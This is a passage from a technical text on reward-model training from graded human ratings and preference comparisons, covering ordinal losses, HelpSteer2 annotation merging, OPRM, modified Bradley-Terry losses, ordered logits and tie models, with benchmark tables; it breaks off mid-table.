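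### Giving credit for a near miss

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades. Suppose the true grade is 5 and two models each give it a probability of 0.2. The first model puts the remaining 0.8 on grade 4, and the second puts it on grade 1. Both have a cross-entropy of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

The ranked probability score accounts for the distance. For each threshold between grades, it takes the predicted probability of a grade at or below that threshold and subtracts 1 if the true grade was at or below it, or 0 if not. It then squares these differences and adds them up. With a true grade of 5, the first model is off by 0.8 at only the threshold between 4 and 5, so it scores 0.8² = 0.64. The second is off by 0.8 at all four thresholds, so it scores 4 × 0.64 = 2.56.

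Ordered heads build the order of the grades into the output. A cumulative-link head is an ordered logit or probit model whose latent value comes from a neural network. CORAL ("consistent rank logits") turns the rating into four yes-or-no questions about whether the grade is above 1, 2, 3 and 4. A grade of 4 gives the answers yes, yes, yes and no. All four questions share one score and differ only by a constant, so their probabilities can't contradict each other as long as the constants are in order. Four separate classifiers could give a 50% chance of a grade above 2 and a 60% chance of one above 3, implying a probability of −10% for grade 3.

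CORAL's loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the four questions. Applying each loss to the two predictions gives:

| Loss when the true grade is 5 | 0.8 on grade 4 | 0.8 on grade 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over grades | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Sum of four yes-or-no cross-entropies | 1.61 | 6.44 |
| Squared error of the mean grade | 0.64 | 10.24 |

The ranked probability score gives every threshold the same weight, but this is a weaker assumption than equal steps between grades. On average, predicting the raters' true grade frequencies gives the best score whatever positive weights the thresholds have. The weights matter only when the model can't match those frequencies and has to trade errors at one threshold against errors at another. For the response graded 1, 1, 5 and 5, a classification head trained with this score still learns the two peaks,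 whereas a cumulative-link or CORAL head generally can't, because it has only one score per response. Cross-entropy also recovers the true frequencies given enough data, so using the order of the grades should help most when ratings are scarce.

### Regression heads and merged grades

The squared-error reward models in HelpSteer2 are language models with an added linear layer. The layer takes the model's representation of the response's last token and outputs five numbers, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality, since longer responses tend to be more helpful. In HelpSteer2-Preference, however, they found that predicting helpfulness alone worked slightly better, with 93.0% accuracy on RewardBench against 92.4% for predicting all five attributes.

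The head learns from merged grades, and merging removes much of the disagreement between raters before training starts. Three people rated each HelpSteer2 response, and if their helpfulness grades were more than 2 apart, two more people rated it. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped any pair of responses where the remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than 2. Together with the vendor's quality checks, this excluded about half of all annotations.

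Suppose the first three raters grade a response 1, 1 and 5, and the next two both give it a 5. Going by helpfulness alone, the three closest grades are 5, 5 and 5, so the response enters the training data as a 5. If the last rater had given it a 1 instead, it would have entered as a 1. The rule is a sensible way to remove one careless rater from a group of five, but here it makes a three-to-two split look unanimous. HelpSteer2's agreement statistic for helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791 after the final filter, but deleting dissenting grades automatically raises measured agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the raters became more reliable.

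Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 grades, including those for pairs that the published dataset leaves out. In 24% of pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They also examined samples from HelpSteer2 and a second dataset by hand, and found that over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In the HelpSteer2 sample, verbosity played a part in 44% of cases and errors in the responses in 24%.

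They then trained squared-error reward models on HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between the predicted grades of the two responses in each pair. A model trained on merged grades predicted an average gap of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. A language model trained on these rewards would be pushed towards one side's preference almost as strongly as if all raters shared it.

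Training on every grade separately made the predicted gaps smaller, but Zhang and colleagues report that the model still treated pairs that raters disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. Squared error helps explain this, because its sum over a response's individual grades equals the number of grades times the squared difference between the prediction and the mean grade, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the prediction. Keeping every grade therefore corrects the distortion from discarding outliers, but a head with one output still can't learn how widely the grades were spread.

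Losing the spread of the ratings matters when a later step needs it. Wang and colleagues used a method called SteerLM 2.0 to train a language model to write responses with chosen attribute grades. The method requires a probability for every grade, but their reward model outputs only one number. To get the probabilities, they assumed a Beta distribution, a family of curves on a bounded interval, with a concentration that matched the training data. When the prediction is in the middle of the scale, this distribution puts about 99% of the probability within one grade of the middle. A response that half the raters loved and half thought useless would therefore be represented as one that nearly everyone found mediocre.

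### Predicting the spread as well

One way to keep the spread is to predict several quantiles. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a set of linear layers for each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, on top of a frozen language model. Each layer predicts one quantile. A second network reads the prompt and sets each attribute's weight, and the output is a weighted mixture of the attributes' distributions. With only five grades, the quantiles jump from one grade to another. For the response graded 1, 1, 5 and 5, every quantile below the median is 1 and every quantile above it is 5.

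Another option is to predict grade probabilities for each rater. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Rubric* for conversations with a technical-support assistant, rated from 1 to 4. Their network has some weights shared by all 24 raters and some specific to each rater, so it can predict different grades from a harsh rater and a lenient one for the same conversation without treating the difference as noise. They trained it with cross-entropy and used the mean of the predicted distribution as the score. In pilot experiments, this slightly outperformed a network trained directly with squared error. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that learning the whole distribution makes fuller use of the ratings.

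Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on all the raters' judgements to predict a distribution. These models were better than standard reward models at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a random pair with disagreement gets a higher disagreement score than a random pair with agreement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

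### Regression against classification on the same labels

If regression and classification both estimate the mean, their accuracy should differ only modestly, and the direct tests are consistent with that. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) compared the two on PRM800k, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. They trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with squared error and one as a classifier. They tested both on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The regression model's average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, was 46.9, against 45.3 for the classifier.

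Pisano and Navigli conclude that regression suits labels with several levels. But they reduced the three levels to two for the classifier by merging "neutral" into "good", so the regression model had more information as well as a different loss. Regression's lead also came mainly from GSM8K, the easiest of the four problem sets, where it scored 61.1 and classification 54.4. On the two hardest sets, classification was ahead by 1.4 and 0.6 points. On a dataset with only two labels, the results were almost identical, at 30.4 for regression and 30.6 for classification.

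*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a larger gap, between a squared-error head and a model that writes the number as text and is trained with cross-entropy on the tokens. The rank correlation with the true values was 0.717 for the head, with rescaled targets, and 0.800 for the model that wrote numbers as text. The targets were measured properties of neural networks, on scales that varied between datasets, so the result is weak evidence about five-grade human ratings.

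A developer can also use both losses. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a classification loss to a regression loss on the same ratings and learns the weight of each during training. The learned weights reflect how uncertain the model is about each task and don't show whether the grades are interval data.

### Grades learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM). The model predicts the probability of each grade a response could receive, but it can learn from pairs of responses in which people only chose the better one.

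OPRM uses the language model's next-token probabilities instead of a separate head. It prompts the model to score one response from 1 to 9, then rescales the probabilities of the nine digits to sum to 1, which gives a distribution over grades. The scale stops at 9 because 10 would usually take two tokens.

Training processes the chosen and rejected responses separately and then calculates the probability that a grade drawn from the first distribution is higher than one drawn from the second. Write p(i) for the probability that the chosen response gets grade i, and q(j) for the probability that the rejected response gets grade j. Then

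P(chosen scores above rejected) = Σᵢ p(i) × Σⱼ q(j), where i runs from 1 to 9 and j from 1 to i − 1.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the chosen response has a 0.5 probability of getting a 6 and 0.5 of getting an 8, and the rejected response has a 0.5 probability of getting a 5 and 0.5 of getting a 7. A 6 beats only the 5, while an 8 beats both, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Ties count as failures, so if both responses were certain to get a 5, the probability would be 0 and the loss infinite.

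Chen and colleagues prove that this loss pushes the two distributions apart. Moving a small amount of the chosen response's probability from grade k to grade k + 1 raises the total by that amount times q(k), because the chosen response now also outscores a rejected response at grade k. In the example, moving 0.1 from grade 6 to grade 8 raises the total from 0.75 to 0.80. Moving the rejected response's probability to lower grades has a similar effect. Since neither move can lower the total, Chen and colleagues conclude that training drives chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

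The proof shows that such moves never increase the loss, but it doesn't show that the probability ends up at the extremes. Once the two distributions no longer overlap, there is nothing more to gain. For example, the loss is already zero if the model is certain that the chosen response is a 6 and the rejected one is a 5. A language model never gives a digit a probability of exactly zero, so some gain remains, but it becomes very small. Middling responses will also be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which should keep their scores near the middle.

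The double sum uses only the order of the grades, so OPRM's training is ordinal. Replacing 1 to 9 with any other increasing numbers would not change the sum. But the reward is the mean of the nine grades weighted by their probabilities, which assumes equal steps between grades. The researchers chose the mean because using the single most probable grade produced so many ties that benchmark performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%.

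They also point out that OPRM can represent disagreement among raters, since a distribution can have two peaks. But comparisons alone don't determine where the peaks should be. Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B. The model fits this perfectly if it predicts that A is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9 and that B always gets a 5. It fits just as well if the predictions for A and B are swapped. None of the experiments compares the predicted spread of grades for a response with the spread of grades that people gave it.

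### Anchoring grades to quality labels

Like Bradley-Terry rewards, grades learned from comparisons have no fixed level, so grades of 4 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one fit the data as well as 9 and 7. OPRM's prompt gives some guidance by describing 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good, but the loss doesn't enforce those meanings.

Chen and colleagues therefore label individual responses "good", "normal" or "bad". In Region Tuning, the first version of their method, the double sum counts only grades in the labelled ranges. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is normal, the total is the probability that the first gets 7 to 9 and the second gets 4 to 6. If those ranges have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 0.42, and it doesn't change when some of the chosen response's probability moves from grade 7 to grade 9. The method trains the model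 to put responses in the right range, but not to separate them further within it.

Region Flooding Tuning fixes this by changing which combinations of grades count toward the total. On a grid of chosen grades against rejected grades, the two labelled ranges form a square. The method expands the square into a triangle, so that higher grades for the chosen response and lower grades for the rejected one raise the total again. Pairs without quality labels can still use the ordinary double sum, so a developer doesn't have to label every pair.

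The researchers trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model on about 130,000 pairs. The two PPE benchmarks test agreement with human preferences and the ability to pick out correct answers, while RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM 7B | 87.8 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| with anchoring | 86.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
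| OPRM 14B | 89.3 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| with anchoring | 87.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| OPRM 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| with anchoring | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| OPRM 72B | 89.3 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| with anchoring | 89.1 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

Anchoring changed overall accuracy by −0.3 to +0.7 points. Without RewardBench, which Chen and colleagues say has contamination problems, the change was +0.3 to +1.0 points.

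OPRM's reported improvement over earlier reward models is 2.9% to 7.4%. Those figures match the lead of the 32B model without anchoring over the best and worst public models in the comparison, GPT-4o (71.3) and a Skywork model (66.8). These models differ from OPRM in size and training data as well as loss. Training the same 32B model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of the loss.

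The researchers suggest that anchoring gave mixed results because many of its labels were noisy. For general-purpose responses, they averaged GPT-4o's grades on several qualities and divided the averages into three levels. For mathematics and coding, they checked responses against the known answers and marked wrong ones as bad. If noise were the whole explanation, anchoring should have done best on mathematics and coding. PPE Correctness did improve at every model size, but the largest losses on RewardBench were in its reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and coding. There the 14B model fell from 96.2 to 84.6 and the 32B model from 96.7 to 88.4.

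### Whether the anchored scores measure absolute quality

Pair accuracy can't show whether a 7 means "good" on any prompt, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Chen and colleagues tested different ranges, in which 0 to 3 was bad, 4 and 5 were normal and 6 to 9 were good. Overall accuracy was 73.8, against 73.9 with the original ranges. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, which it is for ranking. But it also means that accuracy on these benchmarks would barely change if the grades stood for something different.

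Two of their experiments test absolute quality more directly. In one, experts picked 100 very good responses and 100 very poor ones. OPRM already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the poor ones below 5, and anchoring moved the good ones into the 7 to 9 range and the poor ones into the 1 to 3 range. The scores therefore separate clear successes from clear failures across prompts, but the test included no ordinary responses, so a model that scored every response near the top or bottom of the scale could also pass it.

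The second experiment measured calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The team added up the probabilities within each of the three quality ranges and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The average mismatch was 26.7% for the untrained 32B model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% with anchoring. This is better evidence because it uses all three levels. But GPT-4o also supplied most of the general-purpose training labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match GPT-4o's quality ratings. This experiment also reports RewardBench accuracies of 81.0 for OPRM and 90.9 with anchoring, whereas the main results give 91.3 and 88.9. The difference may be because the calibration experiment counted correct quality levels instead of correctly ordered pairs, but the description is unclear.

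In a smaller role-playing experiment, six experts labelled conversations as good, normal or bad, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. The tests measured, among other things, how often the model's highest-scoring response to a prompt was good and how often its lowest-scoring one was bad. Anchoring raised the overall result from 64.3 to 65.4 when the researchers trained on role-play alone, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when they added general preference data. A Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels to weight pairs with a wider quality gap more heavily reached 64.2 and 67.9 in those two settings. Human labels therefore gave a more consistent benefit than the mostly automatic ones, though these tests still compare responses to the same prompt.

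Chen and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary classifier could match anchored OPRM using the same labels and preference pairs. A 32B model that predicted good, normal or bad and used the most probable class as its score reached an overall accuracy of 54.3. When they gave the classes values of 2, 5 and 8 and averaged these values weighted by probability, accuracy rose to 70.6, compared with 73.9 for anchored OPRM. Their text reverses the order of the two classifiers, but the figures are clear. Averaging added 16.3 points and anchored OPRM's special loss added another 3.3, so most of the improvement over the simplest classifier came from treating its three classes as equally spaced numbers.

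## Training a reward model on graded comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a graded comparison, so a pair graded "much better" and a pair graded "slightly better" get the same label. To use the strength of the preference as well, a developer must either decide how far apart the grades are or estimate those distances from the data.

### What a binary choice throws away

Meta's raters compared pairs of responses for its Llama 3 models and graded the preferred one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded all pairs with lower grades.

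Meta's rule can waste a lot of data. It would remove more than half of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, where about 45% have a final grade of "better" or "much better", 33% have "slightly better" and the rest have 0.

Raters often disagree about which of two close responses is better, so a "slightly better" label is more likely than a "much better" label to favor the wrong response. The plain Bradley-Terry loss gives both labels the same weight, so dropping the "slightly better" pairs at least keeps their errors out of training. But it also removes the pairs from which the model could learn that some differences are small.

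### Adding the grade to the Bradley-Terry loss

When a rater prefers A to B, the reward gap is s = r_A − r_B, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(s). Developers have modified this loss in three ways to include the grade.

| Loss | Formula | What the developer sets for each grade |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −ln σ(s − m) | a margin m |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(s) | a weight m |
| Soft label | −p ln σ(s) − (1 − p) ln σ(−s) | a probability p |

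Meta tried the margin loss for Llama 2, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four preference levels. With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 4 has the same loss (0.31) as a gap of 1 without a margin. These margins make each step between grades worth the same amount of reward. They also set that amount at one unit, which multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7 in the Bradley-Terry model. Doubling every margin therefore changes the loss and the rewards the model learns, even though it would be a harmless recoding of interval data.

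In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which gives "much better", "better" and "slightly better" weights of 3, 2 and 1. They point out that this is like repeating the strong pairs in the training data. If one rater finds A much better and three find B slightly better, the verdicts cancel and the scaled loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0, whereas plain Bradley-Terry favours B by 1.10. If "much better" had a weight of 5, the best gap would favour A by 0.51. Adding 1 to each of the original weights also changes the result, to 0.41 in B's favour, so the scaled loss treats grades as a ratio scale, with a true zero at "no preference".

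Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels to a 2024 report by Apple and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four levels. The loss is lowest when the model's probability, σ(s), equals p, so these labels set target reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Although the probabilities are equally spaced, the target gaps differ by 1.21 between the top two levels and by 0.48 between the bottom two. Equally spaced gaps would require unequally spaced probabilities, and the grades provide no basis for choosing between the two.

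Wang and colleagues tested the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5%, 91.5% and 92.7%, respectively. Starting from a reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings, it was 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The scaled loss was 1.0 to 1.2 points better than the plain loss in both cases, while the margin added little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss uses the strength of each preference most effectively, and they used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference.

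The advantage did not clearly carry over to direct preference optimisation. Language models trained with the plain, margin and scaled versions of that method scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, each with a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

### An ordered logit on the reward gap

Afsharrad and colleagues propose estimating the distances between grades from the data. They take the ordered logit used for single-response ratings and replace the latent value of one response with the reward gap between two. Seven grades need six thresholds. Let +3 mean that A is much better and −3 that B is much better, which reverses the signs in the HelpSteer data. Then

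P(grade ≤ k) = σ(τ − s), where τ is the threshold just above grade k.

Suppose the thresholds are at plus and minus 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward gap is 1 in A's favour. The model predicts:

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |

This also explains why strong grades are better evidence of which response is better. At this gap, "+1" is 2.3 times as likely as "−1", while "+3" is 6.6 times as likely as "−3".

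The losses differ most clearly in how hard each label pushes the gap up during training. The size of this push is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. For the ordered logit it has a simple form. If a grade covers the stretch from a to b, the push is σ(a − s) + σ(b − s) − 1, which is zero when the gap is in the middle of the stretch. At a gap of 1, with margins and weights of 3, 2 and 1 and soft labels of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the pushes are:

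| Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The ordered logit leaves the gap for the "+1" pair unchanged because a gap of 1 fits that grade. If the gap grows to 4, the ordered logit shrinks it with a gradient of magnitude 0.89, and the soft label shrinks it with a gradient of magnitude 0.23. Under the plain, margin and scaled losses, another "slightly better" label widens the gap however large it already is.

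The margin loss and the ordered logit give the same gradient for "+3". If each margin is the lower threshold of its grade, the margin loss is the negative log probability that the grade is *at least* as high as the one the rater chose. The loss therefore contains most of a model of raters, although Afsharrad and colleagues object that it has none. It falls short of a full model because it treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more" and fixes the thresholds in advance.

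They also test an all-threshold loss, which adds up a yes-or-no loss for each threshold, as CORAL does for single ratings. For a "+1" label, the gap should be above the four thresholds from −3 to 0.5 and below the two at 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 1, the push is 2.16 for a "+3" label, 1.16 for "+2" and 0.16 for "+1".

These pushes fall by exactly 1 with each step down in grade. For any fixed set of thresholds, the push equals the grade's number minus the mean grade that the ordered logit predicts at that gap, which is 0.84 here. A pair that two raters grade +3 and −1 therefore moves the rewards by the same amount as a pair that both raters grade +1. The thresholds can stretch the reward scale, but the grades still enter the calculation as equally spaced numbers.

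The published formula for this loss also appears to contain an indexing error. It gives grades 0 and +1 the same loss and penalises a "+3" pair if its gap is too large. If the code follows the formula, the experiments may understate how well the loss works.

### Keeping the thresholds under control

Swapping the two responses in a pair should reverse the sign of the grade and change nothing else. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, under the ordered logit, this requires the thresholds to come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. A symmetric model therefore has three thresholds to learn instead of six.

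Raters who favour a position on the screen would break the symmetry. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour the response they read last. Stronger second responses would change only the reward gaps, whereas a reading-order effect would move the thresholds. A developer could allow for a reading-order effect by adding the same learned number to every threshold, which would give the model much less freedom than learning six separate thresholds.

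Another problem with learning rewards and thresholds together is that the model can lower its loss just by scaling them all up. If a pair graded "+2" has a reward gap of 2.25, midway between the thresholds at 1.5 and 3, the model gives the correct grade a probability of 0.36. Doubling every reward and threshold raises that probability to 0.64, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that there is no finite best solution if the model can place every training pair between the correct thresholds. A finite best solution may exist if labels conflict, but a large model that sees the same pairs for eight epochs can memorise most of them. The thresholds kept growing in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments.

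Their remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, where the developer chooses the constant λ. They found that values between 0.1 and 5 worked best and that the right value depended on the model and dataset. This weakens their claim that the method learns its parameters from data instead of relying on manual settings. Squaring also penalises the outer thresholds most. With thresholds at plus and minus 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the outermost pair contributes 18 of the total of 23. The learned distance between "better" and "much better" therefore partly reflects λ and should not be taken as a measurement of how raters use those grades.

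With λ at 0.1, the thresholds settled for a while, jumped, and settled again. Rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from those periods when choosing which models to evaluate.

A single set of thresholds also assumes that all raters use the grades in the same way. This is doubtful for HelpSteer3, whose two vendors delivered such different spreads of grades. Unless the developer gives each vendor its own thresholds, the model can fit that difference only through the reward gaps.

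### Can "slightly better" mean "75% of people prefer it"?

Liu and colleagues defend soft labels with a different interpretation of grades. They treat a binary label as a noisy estimate of the share of a population that would prefer A to B. If 80% of people prefer A, a random rater's label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. They assume that graded labels also average to this share. For example, with labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 for "worse", "same" and "better", raters could choose "same" 40% of the time and "better" 60% of the time, which again averages 0.8.

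If the assumption holds, the soft-label loss has the same expected value for every set of grades, because that value depends only on the average label. The set of grades does change how noisy the labels are. In the example, a binary label has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the three-level label has one of 0.24. With five labels spaced 0.25 apart, raters could choose 0.75 80% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10.

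Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. To calculate it, one gives each training example's loss a random plus or minus sign and finds the model that makes the signed total as large as possible. Bounds on the difference between training and test loss grow with this quantity. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones if both are right on average. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation. It doesn't quantify the improvement, and a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a better model.

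The assumption that grades are right on average is the weak point, because it treats the strength of a preference as the share of people who hold it. Suppose A and B are identical except that B has one typo. Everyone might call A slightly better. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the average label is 0.75, even though 100% of people prefer A. If instead 80% of people find A slightly better and 20% find B slightly better, the average label is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, not 0.8.

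Liu and colleagues propose to fix this by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That would give the grade a definite numerical meaning, but raters would have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. Someone who prefers A but expects most people to prefer B would have to answer in favour of B. Liu and colleagues compare raters to the 787 visitors to an English fair whose guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Those visitors could see the ox, whereas a rater hired for expertise in coding may have little idea of what the wider population prefers.

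However, a developer can easily check the 75% figure if several people have graded each pair. For every "slightly better" verdict, the developer counts how often another rater of the same pair preferred the same response. This count should use the raw grades, not the filtered ones. If the other raters preferred the same response 65% of the time, then 0.65 is a better soft label than 0.75 for that pool of raters. This method replaces the assumption of equal steps with an estimate, but it still gives every pair with the same grade the same probability.

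Liu and colleagues' experiments can't test the assumption that labels are right on average, because the researchers built it into the data. They took about 80,000 pairs with binary labels and used a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model to calculate a preference probability for each pair. From these probabilities, they generated binary, three-level and five-level labels that met the assumption. They then trained two small models, with one and two billion parameters, on each kind of label and averaged the results over five runs.

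| Training labels | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 93.7 |

Going from two levels to three raised RewardBench accuracy by about 3.5 points. Going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

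The simulation probably overstates how much a third level would help with human data. When the preference probability was above 0.5, the three-level label was always "same" or "better", never "worse", while binary labels sometimes favoured the less popular response. The simulation therefore assumed that raters never choose against the majority once they have a "same" option, whereas in the ordered logit example above, 18% of grades favour the response with the lower reward.

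### Ties

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Each tie had a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench and the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the probabilities from the larger reward model.

| Share of ties | Llama, accuracy | Llama, cross-entropy | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, cross-entropy |
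|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 1.04 | 83.2 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 0.33 | 84.9 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 0.42 | 82.8 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 0.53 | 82.4 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 0.69 | 49.3 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that including some ties improves the model. Cross-entropy clearly improves, but the effect on RewardBench accuracy is small and inconsistent. Models trained without ties became far too confident, and replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties largely corrected this. A model trained only on ties can do no better than give every response the same reward, which makes its cross-entropy ln 2, or 0.69.

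The experiment held the total number of pairs fixed, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. A developer who already has ties can keep them without removing any other data, so the experiment may underestimate their value.

A 0 in HelpSteer comes from raters who split between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", since Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with wider disagreement. It is therefore not a tie in this sense, but training on it as a tie is still reasonable because the raters' verdicts nearly cancel out. An ordered logit fitted to the individual grades would not need a grade 0. It would have six grades and five thresholds, with the middle threshold at 0.

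Statisticians have modelled ties in paired comparisons for decades. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, adds a constant λ of at least 1 to Bradley-Terry (this λ has nothing to do with the penalty on thresholds):

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λ e^(r_B)).

The probability that B is preferred has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) shows that P(A preferred) = σ(s − ln λ), so this is the symmetric ordered logit with three grades and thresholds at ±ln λ. With λ = 1.65, the thresholds are at 0.5 and −0.5. At a reward gap of 1, the probabilities are 0.62 for A, 0.20 for a tie and 0.18 for B.

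Liu and colleagues object that λ is an extra setting to tune and that five grades would need two more. But a reward model can learn λ along with its other parameters, as Afsharrad and colleagues' model does with its thresholds. A symmetric model with five grades also has only two thresholds in total.

Davidson proposed another model in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of e^(r_A) and e^(r_B). If a developer drops the ties under this model, the remaining choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so dropping them wastes data but doesn't distort the rewards. Under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the differences in reward. In the example, A wins 77% of the pairs that have a winner, so fitting plain Bradley-Terry to those pairs would give a gap of 1.23 instead of 1.

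Applying Meta's rule to the seven-grade example exaggerates the gap further. If only grades of at least 2 in either direction are kept, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is 1.60. Gaps of 0.5 and 2 are estimated as 0.81 and 3.06. Since all three grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, the rule would mostly rescale the rewards without changing the ranking of responses, and its main drawback is that it discards data.

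### Was the ordered logit new?

Afsharrad and colleagues call their method the "first principled mathematical framework" for using graded preferences to train reward models. They also write that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning before.

The second claim is wrong. Besides the Rao-Kupper model, a special case of theirs, there is Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce Models with an Ordered Response* (1986), which extends paired comparisons to several ordered grades through thresholds on the difference between two items. Agresti's *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992) covers the same cumulative model and an alternative based on the odds between neighbouring grades. Davidson's model is the three-grade case of that alternative.

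The narrower claim about reward models is easier to defend but still too strong. Liu and colleagues had already published a framework for graded feedback with an explicit probability assumption, and they cite two 2024 papers that used the Rao-Kupper model for language model preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues add a way to train a large reward model together with the thresholds for more than three grades, using a penalty that keeps the numbers finite. They also compare their method with the losses that developers were using.

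### How much the ordered logit improves a reward model

For that comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, giving six settings. In each setting, they tested six losses on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that varies the length and formatting of responses to see whether style misleads the reward model. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in each setting, followed by the mean across settings for both benchmarks.

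| Loss | HS2 Llama | HS2 Mistral | HS2 Zephyr | HS3 Llama | HS3 Mistral | HS3 Zephyr | Mean | RM-Bench mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 80.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 75.7 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 62.0 |
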